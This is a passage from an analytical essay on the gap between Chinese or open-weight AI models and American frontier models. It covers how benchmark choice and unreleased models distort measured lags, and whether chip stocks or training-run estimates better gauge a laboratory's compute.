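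Efficiency gains, which chip counts don't measure, shorten the lag even without copying. A developer that trains a model six months later can use better algorithms, cleaner data and faster software, some of which it may have developed itself.

The length of the lag also depends on how analysts measure it. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 at four months, or eight ECI points. It also estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an eight-point gain takes about seven months. Epoch AI describes eight points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. These estimates probably differ because scores jump with each new release instead of rising smoothly.

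The choice of benchmark matters even more. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (October 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found the top Chinese models scored 3% below the top American ones on LiveBench, 81.1 against 83.4. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and the best American model scored 65, a gap of 28%. New models account for some of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse.

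Developers can choose flattering tests too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it in July 2026, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A gap can also close because the tests have become too easy to separate the best models. SemiAnalysis says DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. By then OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, and the gap reappeared on the harder benchmarks that came with it.

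Results for a single skill don't establish the general lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, and finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, likewise placed the earlier GLM-5.2 level in cybersecurity with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents Barry's result as a gap in intelligence generally.

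Public scores also leave out unreleased models. METR learned of three at Anthropic, and Chinese developers may have some too. If American laboratories hold models back for longer than Chinese developers do, public scores understate the real lag.

The restrictions of late 2026 are a poor test of how much rented compute contributed to Chinese models, because American laboratories were strengthening their defences against distillation at the same time. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and some estimates suggest the Chinese lag could reach nine months. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell whether Chinese developers were short of chips or of other companies' outputs.

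### Chip stocks or training runs?

The case for comparing chip stocks is that they leave less room for hidden differences. A laboratory's total stays the same however it divides its chips between RL, experiments and pretraining. To estimate research compute from that total, an analyst needs only the share that goes to research. For OpenAI and Anthropic, annual and half-year estimates of this share range from 49% to 74%, so using the wrong one would distort a lead by a factor of at most 1.5. By comparison, the known final-run shares differ by a factor of 2.4, and the estimate of the run itself may be off by far more.

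An analyst who had only the training estimates for Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 could not have known whether xAI or OpenAI had more total compute. Epoch AI's mid-2025 figures put Grok-3's training compute at seven times GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's capability data later listed Grok-3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter less, which would reduce xAI's lead to 5.5 to 1. But at the end of 2024, shortly before both models came out, OpenAI had almost twice as much total compute as xAI. If the training figures were right, the ratio of total compute to the largest training run would have been about ten times as high at OpenAI as at xAI. If GPT-4.5 was instead at the top of its hardware-based range, that ratio would have been about the same at both companies.

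Chips are harder to hide or copy than a training method, and outsiders can check a laboratory's chip count in more than one way, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI. A laboratory's current chips also limit what it can train next, while a published training run reflects a decision the laboratory made months earlier.

A developer's stock of chips indicates how much compute it could use rather than how much it used. A country's total is weak evidence of how much compute its leading developers have. Google's total is similarly weak evidence for Google DeepMind, whose share of the company's chips is partly a guess. Epoch AI called its early estimates of laboratories' compute more tentative than its standard data work.

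Training-run estimates are especially useful for China, where many leading laboratories publish open models but few disclose their chips. Such an estimate may be the only evidence of how much compute a particular Chinese developer has. At 30% utilisation, the 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have kept about 2,500 H100s busy for 90 days. Moonshot must have had access to roughly that many chips, or to fewer for longer, but it could have had many times more.
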